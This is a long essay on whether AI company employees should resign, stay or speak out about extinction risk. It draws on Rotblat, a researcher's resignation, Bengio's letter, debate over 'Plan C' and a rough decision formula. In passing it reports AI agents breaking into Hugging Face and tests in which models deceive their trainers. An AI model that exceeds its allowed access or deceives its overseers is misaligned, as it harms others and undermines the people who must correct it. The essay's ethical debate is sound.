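The argument also has a version for whole companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Anthropic's strategy, which it calls a race to the top, is to show that responsible practices work and let competition spread them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some good practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly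 always take more interest in the practice.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and that it could set the same example from second place. Some candidates may also praise the practice because they think it will help them get the job. If companies listen to people's reasons for turning them down, they should listen to people's reasons for leaving, so Amodei's mechanism also supports quitting and publicly saying why.

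### What "someone else would do it" excuses

Suppose Dan drives the getaway car in a bank robbery, but Ed would have driven it if Dan had refused, and the bank would have lost the same amount. A court would still convict Dan, and few people would think the verdict unfair. The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a much larger example in *Complicity* (2000). So many aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945 that no single one was needed to cause the firestorm. Kutz argues that the crews were still accountable for what they did together because each member knowingly took part, however little difference he made.

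Under Kutz's principle, an engineer who keeps a large training run going shares responsibility for the model, even if the company could quickly replace her. A cook in the company canteen shares much less, because his work isn't meant to help train models. The principle applies only if the company is doing something wrong, which many employees deny, and it doesn't determine how much blame each person bears.

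Replaceability still matters when a person is deciding what to do. Dan can't say that he saved the bank by staying at home, because someone else would have taken his place. An employee has to ask what she takes part in if she stays, and separately what would change if she left. "Someone else would do it" is relevant only to the second question, and people who use it to answer the first are making the same excuse as Dan.

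The excuse is also less accurate than it sounds. A replacement usually leaves another job, so if a company hires its new engineer from a rival, the rival loses one. Companies compete hard for qualified people, and the next candidate is likely to be a little slower or more expensive. But if the company hires someone who would otherwise have gone into safety research, quitting may do more harm than good.

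### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb programme. He asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

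His departure had no visible effect. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested its first bomb less than seven months later. It didn't signal his objection to his colleagues either, because he had agreed to tell them that he was leaving for personal reasons. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the bomb project must have helped his standing there, but he couldn't have counted on that in 1944.

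Rotblat noticed when his reason for joining no longer applied. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common motive for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others feared for their careers. Some of those who stayed tried to use their position. Leo Szilard, who had urged the American government to start work on a bomb, collected about 70 signatures in July 1945 on a petition against using it on Japan without warning, but President Truman never saw the petition.

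An employee may have joined an AI company because, for example, it was ahead of less careful rivals and would use its lead to work on safety. If the rivals catch up, or the company uses the lead to build a bigger model, that reason is gone, although she still has the salary and the interesting problems. She would notice this more easily if she had written the reason down when she took the job.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

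Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which means he gave up shares he would have received by staying. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter listed a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity. Both reports can be true only if some of the equity had vested or he kept a claim to it, so it is unclear how much money he gave up. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* mentions an unnamed Anthropic engineer, probably Coxon, who resigned and puts the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade above 10%.

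Coxon told Time that fatalism kept some of his colleagues from quitting. He said they had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, though they thought there was a decent chance of the whole thing spiralling out of control anyway. The older chemist made the same argument, but Coxon's colleagues no longer needed anyone to persuade them of it.

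His post about leaving went viral. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz calls the resignation a tipping point in public and political attention. Nate Soares of MIRI went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came in to ask questions such as how much time was left. The political data analyst David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

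Coxon was only partly responsible for this. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and The Tribune attributes the industry's reckoning to both the agents and the resignations. Representative Greg Casar had become worried by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and reacted after both events. A resignation probably gets most attention when the news has already prepared people to believe it, so the same resignation might have gone almost unnoticed a year earlier.

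Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google afterwards. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, but his team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He thought AI was already moving too fast. His case is simpler than Coxon's because he objected to the product itself. Leaving can also free people to talk. When Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with company staff about extinction, most of the speakers were former employees. Mowshowitz says companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, although some speak out while staying.

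### Bengio's letter

A month after Coxon left, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create deep learning, asked others to leave too. He addressed his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. Transformer published it on 8 October.

He begins by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He stopped believing this after ChatGPT was released, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier. His admission shows that one of the ablest people in the field let his liking for the work shape his view of its dangers.

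Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them for good. He says he isn't judging those who stay. He also accepts that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, the need for profit and the race they believe they are in. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing that race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that America must build the technology before China does, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted with it. He thinks nobody is ready to build such systems safely, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time.

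He also offers people who quit another place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time and people. He is recruiting, so he has an interest in people quitting. But the offer changes the choice for safety researchers, who might otherwise think that quitting meant giving up safety work.

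One of Bengio's examples fits his case badly. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control, and the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio takes this as a warning about races, but someone who defends staying at an AI company could take it as a warning about asking one side to stop alone.

### Against stopping alone

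Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued much of that case in his 31 October 2026 post *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander attributes three demands to SURA's supporters. He uses "alignment-pilled" for people and organisations that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously.

- Alignment-pilled companies must stop on their own, whether or not they expect others to go on racing.
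- Alignment-pilled employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Alignment-pilled countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress alone, even if China, for example, carries on.

He adds that the supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which covers everything that works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. He supports Plan A but thinks humanity will probably have to rely on Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C from a critic's point of view in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his summary, the careful companies first widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent,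 they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put everything into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

Quitting threatens this plan at each step. If conscientious engineers leave the careful company, its lead shrinks, leaving less time to spend on safety at the end. If conscientious safety researchers leave, fewer people know how to use that time. The people who remain may also be less willing to stop. For example, a company might have 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 worry about an AI takeover. If 200 of the worried ones resign, and only one in ten of their replacements shares their concern, the company will have 120 worried employees. Managers will find 120 employees easier to ignore than 300 when choosing between spending the lead on safety and launching a product.

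This effect is much smaller when only one person resigns. If one of the 300 leaves and the company hires an ordinary replacement, the expected number of worried staff falls from 300 to 299.1. The company may even listen more carefully to the remaining worried staff for a while after losing a respected researcher. Mowshowitz accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone carried it out, but says a few more resignations could help or hurt it. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance.

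He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause, though best, probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance depends on the fallback. He agrees that the world should prepare for both, but it isn't obvious to him that each person or group must. A movement can have some members inside the companies and others outside calling for a halt, as long as the outsiders don't wreck the insiders' work.

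### How the conclusion depends on the odds

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. He thinks a really good version of Plan C, which he calls Plan C+, has at least a 90% chance of working. He explained that a world with such a plan is much better than the one he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half of 25%. Because he got the 90% by adjusting his general estimate, it isn't separate evidence that the plan works.

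Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks Plan C is possible but sees several ways it could fail. One is that the companies seem unlikely to carry it out well, even if the method is sound. The figure that matters to an employee is the chance that Plan C works given how her own company is likely to carry it out, and that could be far below 90%.

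Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would raise the chance of a pause to 12% but cut Plan C's chance of success by a fiftieth.

Someone who thinks Plan C has a 75% chance of working should oppose the resignations, because they would lower the total chance of survival from 77% to about 76.1%. Someone who gives Plan C a 10% chance should welcome them, because they would raise the chance of survival from 18.5% to about 20%. Both people make the same assumptions about what the resignations would do and differ only on how likely Plan C is to work. The break-even point is about a 50% chance, so Alexander and a pessimist like Yudkowsky can both be reasoning correctly.

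The calculation assumes that resignations damage Plan C, which Mowshowitz disputes. If resignations don't damage it, they are worthwhile on any estimate under which a pause is safer than a race. Alexander also thinks that SURA lowers the chance of a pause. If he is right, even the pessimist should oppose it. The attention Coxon received is some evidence that he is wrong, at least about one well-timed resignation.

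### Whether anyone holds the view he attacks

Alexander wrote of a consensus for SURA among rationalists and effective altruists. Mowshowitz denies this, saying that even a weak version, with some fallback, is a minority position and that the full version is rare. Alexander had himself made fun of this kind of confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. In it, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, which the supporter says he doesn't think would work either.

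Some people do argue that employees should quit. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining it. But her organisation campaigns for an international treaty, so she isn't relying on one country to stop alone. Bengio makes the same demand more gently, and LawZero is his plan if the race continues. Neither Elmore nor Bengio fits Alexander's definition, but his argument about the fallback still applies to their advice to employees.

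Buterin describes SURA more narrowly, as advice that employees who think their company is reckless should stop working there immediately and explain their concerns to the media and governments. His version includes nothing about whole countries, so part of the disagreement comes from people using the same acronym for different proposals.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander picked a weak target, which he says Alexander admits deep in the post. Irving, an alignment researcher, defends a limited halt. A company would announce that it has stopped frontier training runs, and possibly smaller capabilities research too. It would define the halt to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Staff would move to alignment and product work, and training would resume if no other company followed. Anthropic's six-week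 delay in November had some of these features.

Irving also disputes that companies always agree more readily to a pause if it is conditional on others pausing. Suppose one company promises to stop if its main rival "substantially slows down", and the rival cancels one training run but starts a slightly smaller one. Somebody must then decide from disputable evidence whether the condition has been met, and Irving doubts that companies often act on such evidence. His proposal gives an employee options besides resigning and racing, since she can ask her employer for a limited halt or for a transfer out of capabilities work.

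### Lesser evils

The deeper disagreement is whether a person may help the better side in a race that nobody should be running. Buterin thinks Plan C is the same argument as the openly nationalist case for building AI first. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before others do. He tests this against a principle from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one of these essays, Alexander distinguished weapons that favour the side in the right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because people at every company can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one.

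*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's reply. He says his first choice is still a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He only denies that the better side should surrender if both fail. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't urge decent people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he considers terrible, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

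Ben Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can threaten everyone before a worse country does. In the last, which is close to a literal description, a company that was working on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

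Pace's examples, unlike Alexander's, capture the risk that people cause the disaster they are trying to prevent. A Ukrainian soldier who fights well doesn't risk destroying Ukraine, but a careful company that wins the race may lose control of its own system, which would kill everyone just as surely as if a careless company had won. Nuclear deterrence is a poor match for a similar reason. A country can keep a bomb for decades without using it, while Plan C ends with the careful company releasing its system.

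Pace's examples have a weakness too. In the first two, the reader plays a government that has already stopped the worse group and only has to decide how to treat the other. An Anthropic engineer hasn't stopped anyone, and is more like a Mexican citizen who sees two militias marching on the capital and has no army. She might reasonably prefer one of them to win, but joining it goes further than preferring it, and helping it march faster goes further still.

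### Working out whether to leave

An employee can put most of these considerations into one rough sum:

gain from leaving = k(1 − r) + s − a(1 − q) − i

Here k is the harm her capabilities work does, and r is its replaceability, from 0 if nobody else would do it to 1 if someone else would do all of it. The variable s is the signal she sends by leaving, a is the value of her safety work, q is the replaceability of that safety work, and i is the influence she loses by leaving. The units are invented, so only the sign and rough size of the answer are meaningful.

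| Employee | Harm avoided, k(1 − r) | Signal, s | Safety work lost, a(1 − q) | Influence lost, i | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (k = 10, r = 0.8, a = 1, q = 0.5) | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +3.5 |
| Safety, hard to replace (k = 1, r = 0.8, a = 10, q = 0.5) | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −3.8 |
| Safety, easy to replace (k = 1, r = 0.8, a = 10, q = 0.9) | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.2 |

On these numbers the capabilities employee should leave, even if she is completely replaceable, since with r = 1 the gain is still +1.5. In that case the signal is her only reason to go, and leaving without telling anyone why would result in −1.5. A transfer to safety work at the same company would prevent the same 2 units of harm and keep her influence, but it would send little signal. If her safety work would be equally useful inside or outside the company, a transfer is better than resigning when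 the signal is worth less than the 1 unit of influence she would lose by leaving. The signal may well be worth less than that if she is the twentieth person to resign in a month.

Whether the safety employee should quit depends almost entirely on q, the share of her work that a successor would do. Leaving becomes better when q reaches 0.88, but few people can say whether a successor would do 80% or 90% of what they do. If she accepts Bengio's offer and does work at LawZero that is worth more than 3.8 units and would not otherwise get done, leaving is better even if she is hard to replace at her company.

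The sum also sets k at only 1, which assumes her work is mostly harmless. The researcher whose tests bring a release forward by three months may do much more harm than that. With k = 10 and r = 0.5, the result for the hard-to-replace safety employee becomes +1. So before she compares herself with her colleagues in capabilities, she needs to know whether her results ever delay a release or only make it easier.

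The same formula applies to George's case. His rival would do more harm than he would, so r is above 1. With k = 10, r = 1.2 and nothing else at stake, the gain from refusing is −2, so George should take the job. The formula also applies to Alexander's argument. He thinks that a and i are large for conscientious staff at the leading companies, because the fallback depends on those staff, and that publicity for unilateral stopping may make s negative.

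An employee making these estimates usually has shares that vest next year and friends on her team, so she is likely to overestimate both her influence and how much worse her successor would be. Bengio spent years reasoning this way without noticing. The employee could ask a friend in another industry to estimate q and i from her account of the last year, including how often her managers changed a decision because of her. People who have already resigned have the opposite bias and tend to remember their influence as smaller than it was.

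### What the sum leaves out

Every term in the formula compares what happens if she leaves with what happens if she stays. Someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself will object that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose a prison offers a man a job torturing inmates and truthfully tells him that the other applicant would be crueller. The inmates would suffer less if he accepted, but most people think he should still refuse.

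Adding a large penalty for doing wrong wouldn't fix the formula. Suppose the penalty is 20 units for each person who does the work, and an employee could keep two others from doing it by taking part herself. Under the formula, she should then take part, because one penalty is smaller than two. But a person who thinks the work is wrong believes that she must not do it, which is different from wanting as few people as possible to do it.

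She still has to say what makes it wrong. The most likely answer is that the company exposes 8 billion people to a risk of death that they never agreed to. Any sensible limit on such risks has to be high enough to let people drive to work, but a 10% chance of extinction is far above it. An employee who accepts that figure and thinks her company adds to it can't defend herself by saying the risk is small. If she sincerely thinks her company reduces the total risk, she has a defence, although the torturer's employer offered the same one.

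An employee also has to decide which jobs the objection to working at an AI company covers. It clearly covers training larger models. It may not cover the work of a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model, since the danger would be greater without him. Safety research falls in between. Williams's argument doesn't settle which jobs are covered, because integrity depends on a person's own commitments. It explains why George, the chemist in his example, may refuse a weapons job even though the outcome will be worse, but it doesn't show that a chemist with different convictions would be wrong to accept.

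Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he calls building something that might kill everyone "rather deontologically evil" and rejects the excuse that someone else would do it. He allows that weighing the harms and benefits may at some point justify doing it anyway, provided the person doesn't pretend it is innocent. An employee who stays on those terms owes the public more than one who sees nothing wrong with her job, and should be readier to leave if the benefits fail to appear. An employee who thinks no benefit could justify the work should leave even if her sum comes to −3.8. Rotblat's sum would probably have been slightly negative too, since he gave up what influence he had and his departure barely affected the project.

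## How public advocacy differs from personal commitment

Rotblat acted on his conviction by leaving the bomb project, but he didn't tell his colleagues why and made no public case for it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did roughly the reverse in September 2026, when he stated his concern publicly but stayed in his job. Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

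An advocate tries to change what other people do, while someone making a personal commitment decides what she will do herself. Suppose wood smoke is making the children on a street ill. Anna petitions the council to ban wood stoves but keeps using her own. Bea doesn't sign the petition, but she removes her stove. If Anna succeeds, 50 chimneys will stop smoking, including hers. Bea has stopped only one, but it stays stopped whatever the council decides. Anna may well do more for the children, although Bea has given up more and isn't open to a charge of hypocrisy.

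### What each act costs and promises

The size of a sacrifice is a poor measure of commitment, because a person can give up a great deal while committing herself to very little. A researcher who resigns may lose friends and a fortune in shares, yet she could start work at a rival the following week. If she signs a pledge never to do capabilities work again, she loses nothing that day but rules out most of the best-paid jobs in her field.

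| Act | Usual cost | What it promises | Who can check it | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | A few minutes, and for company staff perhaps a manager's displeasure | Nothing beyond agreement with the text | Anyone can check the name | Weak, but stronger if the signer's employer dislikes the text |
| Arguing in public | Time and reputation, and for staff some influence at work | To answer for the view later | Anyone can compare old and new statements | Moderate if the argument goes against the speaker's interest |
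| Refusing an investment | The profit, which nobody knows for years | Nothing about the next offer | Usually only the investor and the company | Strong if someone confirms the offer |
| Changing jobs to do safety work | Pay, seniority and time spent retraining | Work for as long as the job lasts | The new employer and colleagues | Moderate, but weak if the new job is also better paid |
| Leaving a job | Salary, unvested shares and influence | Nothing about the next job | Anyone can check the departure, but few people know the sum lost | Strong if the loss is large |

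Signing a statement commits a person to little, partly because drafters want as many signatures as possible. Max Tegmark explains in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that the *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves its terms loose on purpose, so that lawyers can settle the details once there is political will for a ban. Fortune (2026) found the wording of the July 2026 employees' letter careful and slightly vague, and Zvi thought it went about as far as a letter could without losing signatures. A long list of names therefore shows what the most cautious signatory would accept, and many of the others may believe something much stronger.

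People who argue in public open themselves to more scrutiny, because anyone can quote their old arguments back to them, but they can still argue without saying what they themselves will do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once someone has taken in what is at stake. That statement doesn't identify which of OpenAI's projects he would stop.

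Outsiders also can't easily see how hard it is for an employee to argue publicly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's process for reviewing papers and blog posts as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a text would come across, and the process influenced which projects people were willing to start. If OpenAI's researchers publish few pessimistic papers, they may be optimistic, or they may be avoiding what they expect reviewers to object to.

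Outsiders can't easily check whether a new job involves work on AI risk. An engineer who moves to a safety team may spend her week making a chatbot more pleasant for customers, and only her colleagues will know.

### What a costly signal proves

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of sincerity because it would be a burden to someone who did not mean it. The size of the burden matters less than how much more likely sincere people are than insincere people to accept it.

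For example, an observer might think there is a 50% chance that a researcher who talks about extinction believes in the danger. If 10% of sincere researchers would resign over it, but only 1% of insincere ones, her resignation should raise the observer's estimate to 91%. If she stays, the estimate should fall only to 48%, because 90% of sincere researchers would stay too. Staying would be strong evidence of insincerity only if nearly every sincere researcher would resign. If 90% of them would, her staying should lower the estimate to 9%.

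The figures also depend on what the person gives up. A researcher gives up little by resigning if her vested shares have already made her rich, if she expects to be fired, or if she has a new company to publicise.

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes what is probably the largest signal anyone has suggested. A company would close, and its leaders would announce that they don't know how to make the technology safe and don't want to be the ones who build something that kills everyone. Developers often say that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the technology, but the post questions whether this would still be true after such an announcement. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be very unlikely to do this as a marketing ploy, though one close to bankruptcy might.

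Such a signal would show that the company's leaders were frightened, but they could still be wrong about the danger. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller left crops in their fields and gave away property because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. They were sincere but mistaken. A sacrifice also doesn't prove that the person chose well, since someone can give up a career to do something useless.

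### The demand that safety researchers speak out

Few employees will resign, so some critics ask less of them. Buteau and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addressed people who joined AI companies to make them safer, who think the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in disempowerment or extinction, and who would prefer a ban on AGI. Buteau, who writes online as Ishual, and Bagiński had these requests:

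- Employees who hold this view should tell the public that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until people know how to do it safely.
- Employees with influence should press their company to let staff say so without retaliation, and should announce it publicly if the company refuses.
- Other people who worry about AI should praise those who join a company and speak out, and should distrust the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

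An employee who agrees doesn't have to resign, call the industry insane or ask her own company to stop alone. She can even tell her colleagues that if someone has to win the race, she hopes their company does. But Buteau and Bagiński don't count her as having spoken out if her colleagues can't tell whether she would prefer a ban to racing.

Buteau and Bagiński think silence misleads because of what others infer from it. Legislators who want to know whether the alarm is serious look to the companies' own safety staff. If 200 of those staff want a worldwide halt and never mention it, legislators will conclude that the people closest to the technology are content. The 200 will draw the same false conclusion about one another. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Buteau and Bagiński add that silence gives an alibi to colleagues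 who joined for the money or the fun, since outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

They also worry that a job at an AI company changes people. An employee may arrive with ambitious plans and end up as one of the few good people left, staying because someone worse would replace her. They admit that speaking out doesn't prevent this, but a public statement from her first month would at least give her friends something to hold her to.

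Supporters don't think a warning about extinction is enough. One wrote in the comments that a politician who hears only that AI could kill everyone may take it as a request for research money, or as a reason to put the more careful company in charge. The supporter had heard that some politicians respond by asking whether the experts actually want to stop.

The main objections came from Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He doesn't think a ban is the best thing to push for, because he considers it politically unachievable and likely to be badly implemented, and he doesn't think alignment is so hard that every current approach must fail. These are good reasons for him not to campaign for a ban, but they address only part of the request, because someone can tell the public that a coordinated halt would be better than a race and add that she doesn't expect one.

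Nanda also expected to lose influence if he called for a ban. He thought that either nobody would notice or people at the company would be annoyed. Senior figures might see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would harm his colleagues too. He didn't expect companies to fire anyone for a single remark, but he thought they would stop letting that person give interviews. He preferred internal memos and comments in company-wide channels. He would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees could be persuaded to call for a ban publicly.

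Nate Soares replied that 12 respected people inside one company would be enough to make the view easier to voice there. As a modest example, he described a researcher mentioning at the start or end of a technical podcast that she thinks the situation is mad and would prefer everyone to stop, including her own company. If her company then barred her from interviews, he thought she should consider working elsewhere, because her research would help make the race look respectable. Nanda answered that press officers' job is to avoid bad headlines, and that their caution is little evidence of whether engineers or executives will listen to an employee.

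Nanda is probably right about how large companies work. But Soares sensibly answers that a researcher who gets a warning can contest it. Senior people then have to decide whether safety staff may state a view that eminent scientists share, and she learns something about her influence either way. If they won't let her talk about it for 20 seconds on a podcast, she should lower her estimate of how much they will listen to her when a release is at stake.

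People may also fear speaking publicly more than the consequences warrant. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague dread of doing so, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI. Employees have since become bolder. By September 2026, more than 1,300 had signed the July letter, according to CBS News, although they were asking for tools to slow development, not a ban.

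Another commenter had signed the 2023 pause letter but later thought it was premature. Early calls for a pause can use up political goodwill that people will need later, when the evidence is better and automated researchers could get more done during one. This is a fair worry about demanding a pause this spring, but it applies less to saying that a coordinated halt would be better than a race. A person can say that now, and legislators can still quote it in five years.

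The commenters disagreed about what counts as a public stance. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seems really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. Many readers thanked him for doing what the post had asked. Nanda pointed out that someone could agree with Gao's sentence and still oppose every government ban, for example because she expects researchers to solve alignment in time. Another OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was tiny, and was happy to work on capabilities. If everyone spoke frankly, outsiders would hear much disagreement as well as alarm.

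The third request could also make public statements weaker evidence that the speakers mean what they say. If people who worry about AI admire employees who speak out, some employees will speak out to be admired.

### Whether silence amounts to lying

Connor Leahy and Gabe had already made a harsher charge in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Their argument runs like this:

- Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI.
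- In public they promote milder measures and don't mention that belief.
- Listeners conclude, wrongly, that these people think development can acceptably continue.
- Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying.
- Therefore these people are lying.

Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that people in AI safety praised these policies much more loudly than they admitted wanting a halt. As a result, others told Leahy and Gabe that they were a minority even within AI safety, and Amodei could present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Gabe wanted people to be honest even if those people thought honesty made catastrophe more likely. They thought politicking has more bad side effects than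 people expect, and that each lie makes it harder for potential allies to find one another.

The fourth premise is too broad. A man who takes iron tablets and never mentions it predictably leaves his colleagues with a false belief about his diet, but he isn't lying. The most prominent reply on the Effective Altruism Forum was that people may honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because $15 might pass, provided she doesn't deny wanting $20.

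A better test is what she says when asked. One commenter described advisers in Washington who promote AI regulation by warning about bioweapons, although an AI takeover worries them more. They aren't lying, because they do believe in the bioweapon risk. But they would be lying if a senator asked about takeover and their answer understated how likely they think it is. A vague answer is harder to judge. When asked at a Senate hearing how great the risk from AGI was, one witness said he didn't know, then recommended testing and audits. One commenter thought this misrepresented the witness's beliefs, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

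Leahy and Gabe also accused particular people of holding a belief they may not have held. They called Paul Christiano's silence the loudest. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter thought that scaling policies, properly implemented and required by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. Both disagreed with Leahy and Gabe about what to do, and neither was concealing a wish to stop everything at once.

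Readers had no way to check the private conversations the charge depended on. The phrase "in a saner world" makes the charge even harder to check, since a person may want a halt in a world with reliable treaties and oppose one in this world. The charge holds for someone who tells friends that all development should stop and then tells a legislator that only extremists want a moratorium, but it is weaker for someone who does not mention her preferred policy in a ten-minute meeting about testing standards.

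Another objection is that public advocacy can take experts beyond what they know. One commenter observed that climate scientists helped their cause by telling the public that warming was real, but thought that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Similarly, an alignment researcher knows more than most people about how models fail but may know no more than they do about treaties. She can say that she prefers a halt and make clear that she is speaking as a citizen.

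### "If you believed it, you would act differently"

Critics use this sentence to conclude that the speaker is insincere, that she is failing in a duty, or that the danger isn't real.

One argument for calling an advocate insincere is that if she believed what she says about AI risk, she would act a certain way, and she doesn't, so she must not believe it. The logic is valid, but the assumption about how she would act is usually the problem, because what a person does also depends on what she thinks will work, what else she values and how brave she is. For example, critics sometimes ask people who fear AI why they still pay into a pension. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% also puts the chance of avoiding it at 90%, so she still has good reason to save for retirement.

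The critic has a better case against builders, who are adding to the thing they fear. But Down To Earth lists three reasons they might carry on: they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think people can make dangerous systems safe only by building and testing them, and they expect someone else to build those systems first if they stop. All three are disputable, but a person who accepts a bad argument for staying can still be sincere about the danger.

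A critic who accuses an advocate of failing in a duty to solve alignment assumes that she believes her own warnings about AI, so the critic can't also claim that she invented the danger.

The third conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and warns a patient that they cause cancer may be weak or a hypocrite, but smoking is just as dangerous for the patient. Likewise, AI systems would be as dangerous as they are now even if every AI researcher who warned about extinction were a fraud.

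A speaker's conduct can be indirect evidence for a claim when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a geologist warns villagers that the dam above them will burst tonight, then goes home to sleep below it. The villagers have some reason to doubt that he believes his own warning, and so less reason to believe it themselves. But once he publishes his measurements, other geologists can check them, and his own behavior hardly matters. Much of the evidence about AI is public in this way, including tests in which models deceive the people who train them.

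Hubinger's post is a good test case for all three conclusions. He wrote that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he also said he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that might come from AI systems improving themselves.

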